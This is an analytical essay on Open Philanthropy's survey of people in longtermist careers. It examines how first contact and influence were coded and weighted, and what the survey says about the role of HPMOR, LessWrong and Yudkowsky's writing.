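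Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied, or about 90 per cent. The form took two to three hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the EA Survey, and each respondent received $200 or had it donated to a charity of their choice. Because so few people declined, the choice of whom to invite matters much more than who chose to reply. If the advisers knew many people through rationalist circles, for instance, they would have recommended more people who had come through LessWrong or HPMOR.

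The organisers wanted to study recent influences, so they asked for people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. But newcomers typically took two to four years to attract an adviser's attention. The median respondent had first met the ideas in 2015, the year Yudkowsky finished HPMOR, and Rose thought most of the recorded effects took place between 2015 and 2018. The sample therefore underrepresents both very recent arrivals and people who came through the book in its early years and were already established by 2017. The EA Survey found that LessWrong was mainly an early route, so the shortage of early arrivals probably matters more for HPMOR, and this survey may understate the book's part in the careers of longtermists as a whole.

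### How Rose coded first contact

Respondents wrote an "origin story" of one or two paragraphs and then, in a separate question, described how they first learned of effective altruism or adjacent ideas, without choosing from a list. Rose read both answers and tagged each person with up to three sources. Most people got one tag, but about 15 per cent got more, either because they did not make clear which source came first or because they had come across several independently at about the same time. Someone who mentioned LessWrong and HPMOR without saying which came first could count under both, so the two shares may overlap.

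The survey's definition of adjacent ideas included longtermism, work on global catastrophic risks, and the parts of rationalist thought that concern improving the world. The adjacent ideas people most often described were rationality and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about threats to humanity's survival. The definition's wording favours HPMOR, because if Maya had started her story with the novel instead of LessWrong, Rose would have counted it.

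Rose used the tag "personal contact" only when another person was central to the experience. If a friend casually mentioned HPMOR to someone who loved it and went on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy counted that person under HPMOR. Rose did the same for people whose friends had recommended the Sequences.

The intuition behind this rule was that anyone could have played the friend's part, whereas "HPMOR has to be HPMOR". That is a judgement about what would have happened without the friend or the book, which the coding did not try to capture elsewhere, and Rose conceded that the distinction "may be ill-advised and inconsistent". The intuition is also questionable, since a reader might never have opened a long Harry Potter fan fiction unless a trusted friend had recommended it.

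Rose also recorded that another person had played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36 per cent), about 10 percentage points more than the share tagged "personal contact". So roughly 22 people had some help from a friend, partner or relative but were counted under another source. Those 22 were spread across HPMOR, the Sequences, 80,000 Hours and other sources, so counting them under personal contact instead would have taken only some of them from HPMOR.

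Rose applied a stricter rule to the philosopher Peter Singer. Several respondents had read *Animal Liberation* or another of his early works and discovered effective altruism separately, years later. Rose did not count those books as first contact because they do not mention the movement, but HPMOR could count without mentioning it because rationality was one of the adjacent ideas. This measure therefore makes the novel look better relative to Singer's books than a single rule would.

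### What the first-contact results show

Open Philanthropy published each source's share in a chart and gave no number for HPMOR in the text. It did write that a "somewhat larger percentage" came from LessWrong and from HPMOR than in the 2020 EA Survey. The EA Survey had no option for HPMOR, so it is fairest to compare the two sources' combined share with that survey's figure for LessWrong, about 8 per cent.

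Eight per cent of 217 is about 17 people. If the true gap between the surveys were three points, it would amount to six or seven respondents. A commenter on the results calculated that, if the respondents were a random sample of a larger population, the 4 per cent who first met the ideas in a class at school or university could represent anywhere from 2.1 to 7.7 per cent of that population. A similar share for HPMOR would be just as uncertain.

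Several things besides the kind of work people do could also explain the difference. Open Philanthropy asked a broader question and allowed more than one source per person, and both would raise the count. Most of its respondents had arrived before podcasts and other newer routes grew rapidly. About 2 per cent of them first met the ideas through a podcast, compared with about 7 per cent in the EA Survey, and Rose attributed that gap to the shortage of recent arrivals.

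Rose compared the two charts by eye and thought they looked broadly similar. Personal contact came first in both. A larger gap would not have been surprising, given how many AI and long-term supporters in the 2018 EA Survey had come through LessWrong.

Thirteen respondents (6 per cent) described finding two groups of ideas separately, often rationality and effective altruism, and only later learning that they were connected. Rose guessed that the real number was much higher, because no question had asked about this. Any of the thirteen who first encountered these ideas through HPMOR would probably have found effective altruism without it.

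### Four ways of giving credit

Open Philanthropy wanted to find out what had helped people rather than what came first, so it drew up a list of 34 "influences": organisations, pieces of writing, and places for discussion such as forums and local groups. It also asked open questions about what had mattered in people's lives, and calculated four measures from all the answers.

| Measure | What respondents did | List shown first? | Small effects count? |
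|---|---|---|---|
| Impact points | Rated how much each of the 34 influences had helped or hindered them | Yes | Yes |
| Top influences | Named up to three that had helped most | Yes | No |
| Top factors | Named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they could expect to do | No | No |
| Mentions | Brought something up anywhere in their open answers on what had mattered | No | Yes |

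For the first measure, an influence earned 1 point from each person it had slightly helped, 3 from each it had helped and 10 from each it had helped a lot, and it lost the same amounts for hindering people to the same degrees. Respondents could give the highest rating to only three influences. If they ticked more than one rating for the same influence, Open Philanthropy averaged them, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" came to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

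Open Philanthropy also produced a version of each measure that gave more weight to respondents with more valuable careers. A group of advisers estimated how much good each respondent's career would do and turned the estimates into weights, so that two respondents with a weight of 50 counted as much as one with a weight of 100. An influence's score is the sum of *w* × *v* over all respondents, where *w* is the respondent's weight and *v* is the number of points they gave the influence. Its published share is that score divided by the total for all influences.

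Suppose Maya has a weight of 20 and reports that Yudkowsky's writing helped her a lot and that LessWrong helped her. She adds 20 × 10 = 200 points to his writing and 20 × 3 = 60 to LessWrong. A colleague with a weight of 100 who reports only that LessWrong helped adds 100 × 3 = 300 points to it. LessWrong then has 360 points and Yudkowsky's writing has 200, even though only his writing received the top rating.

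Most weights were below 100 but a few were far higher, so a handful of people could change the weighted results substantially. OpenAI, for example, did much better with weights than without, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate their employer well. Rose stressed that the weights involved a lot of guesswork. People who had worked in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do something impressive. The main results changed little when Rose left out roughly the 30 per cent of respondents with the lowest weights, whom the advisers knew least about.

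### Yudkowsky's works and LessWrong

Yudkowsky's works were in the top tier of influences, which did well on most of the measures. The others in that tier were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the works of Bostrom and Singer. LessWrong was in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. These three did as well as the top tier on some measures and clearly worse on others.

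Neither tier has a separate entry for HPMOR. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to separate the effect of LessWrong from that of the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing. HPMOR fits most naturally under his other writing, though the instruction, as Rose described it, does not name the novel. In the open answers, no influence missing from the list of 34 was important to many people. The closest was the blog *Wait But Why*, which was important to only a few. So either the list covered HPMOR in some form, or few people mentioned it.

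If the novel shared an entry with the essays, people who had read only the Sequences and people who had read only HPMOR would have ticked the same box, so the high placing can't be used to work out how much credit belongs to each. More than half of LessWrong census respondents had finished the novel, so many respondents to this survey had presumably read both, and might have struggled to divide the credit even if asked.

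No influence received more than 10 per cent of the impact points, and if HPMOR was only part of the entry for Yudkowsky's works, its own share was smaller than that entry's. These shares don't show how many people the book helped. If all 217 respondents had credited the same ten influences equally, and nothing else, each influence would have received 10 per cent of the points despite having helped everyone.

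Respondents gave 867 answers to the open question about the top four factors in their lives. About 62 per cent of these were neither specific people nor anything like the items on the list, such as a supportive family or an open mind. The rest were spread so widely that the Centre for Effective Altruism came third before weighting, though fewer than 16 people named it. Rose argued that even small numbers were worth knowing about in this group. The funder expected so much from each career that something could represent a lot of good if just five people, or about 2 per cent, said it had meaningfully affected them.

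Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure. Because of how it had chosen the respondents, it feared that a low score would make an organisation or a piece of writing look worse than the evidence justified. It offered to discuss sharing parts of a fuller version with people who needed the figures for their work.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

People gave different answers depending on whether they had seen the list. Local groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the two weighted measures based on open questions, but fourth and seventh on the two based on the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when people had the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when they did not.

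Individuals were inconsistent too. Of 50 respondents Rose looked at closely, about a fifth had named one organisation, piece of writing or discussion forum among their top four factors, then later passed over it for another they had not named before. Rose was inclined to trust the prompted answers less, because people asked whether something helped them may instead say whether they like it, but a list can also remind people of things they had forgotten. Rose recommended giving all four measures roughly equal weight.

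Affection is a particular worry with a novel, because a reader who loved HPMOR at 17 might rate Yudkowsky's writing highly even if it had little effect on their career. But his works did well on many measures, both prompted and unprompted, so the list alone is unlikely to explain their place in the top tier. The first-contact results came from open answers, so nobody named HPMOR there merely because it was on a list.

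Respondents also knew that the survey came from Open Philanthropy, which could see their names and made grants in fields where many of them worked. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking for this reason, and because some people may have credited it for organisations it funded. Rose thought the answers were otherwise highly honest, and the instructions had encouraged people to voice criticism even when it rested on a gut feeling. Respondents had little apparent reason to name a free novel to please a funder. If anything, like the MIT students Alexander described, they may have been shy about tracing a serious career back to Harry Potter fan fiction.

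### The people who were put off

The list included ten influences that Rose classed as rationalist or close to it. Respondents were more likely to dislike these than the other influences, and more likely to report that they had done harm. Some rationalist organisations and writings still scored well on these questions, and some had a large positive effect overall. The published text does not break the reactions down by item, so we cannot tell whether respondents disliked Yudkowsky's fiction.

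The survey was also least able to record negative reactions. Rose called it primarily data about success stories, since anyone who had turned away from the ideas completely would not have been on an adviser's list. If HPMOR drew ten people into longtermist work and put another ten off rationalists, the survey could have found the first ten but would have missed the others unless something else later changed their minds.

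Following up with everyone who received a copy of the book would avoid this problem. Mikhail Samin, who ran a crowdfunding campaign that printed 21,000 copies in Russian, was well placed to do this. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) reported having contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had received the novel after winning Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science or the natural sciences. More than 60 of them had won medals at the international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. Almost nobody had followed up with them by then, because Samin and others in the Russian-speaking effective altruism community were too busy. In May 2026 Samin posted data on what the winners think of the book. These opinions alone can't show how many readers went on to longtermist work, or how many would have done so without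 a free copy.
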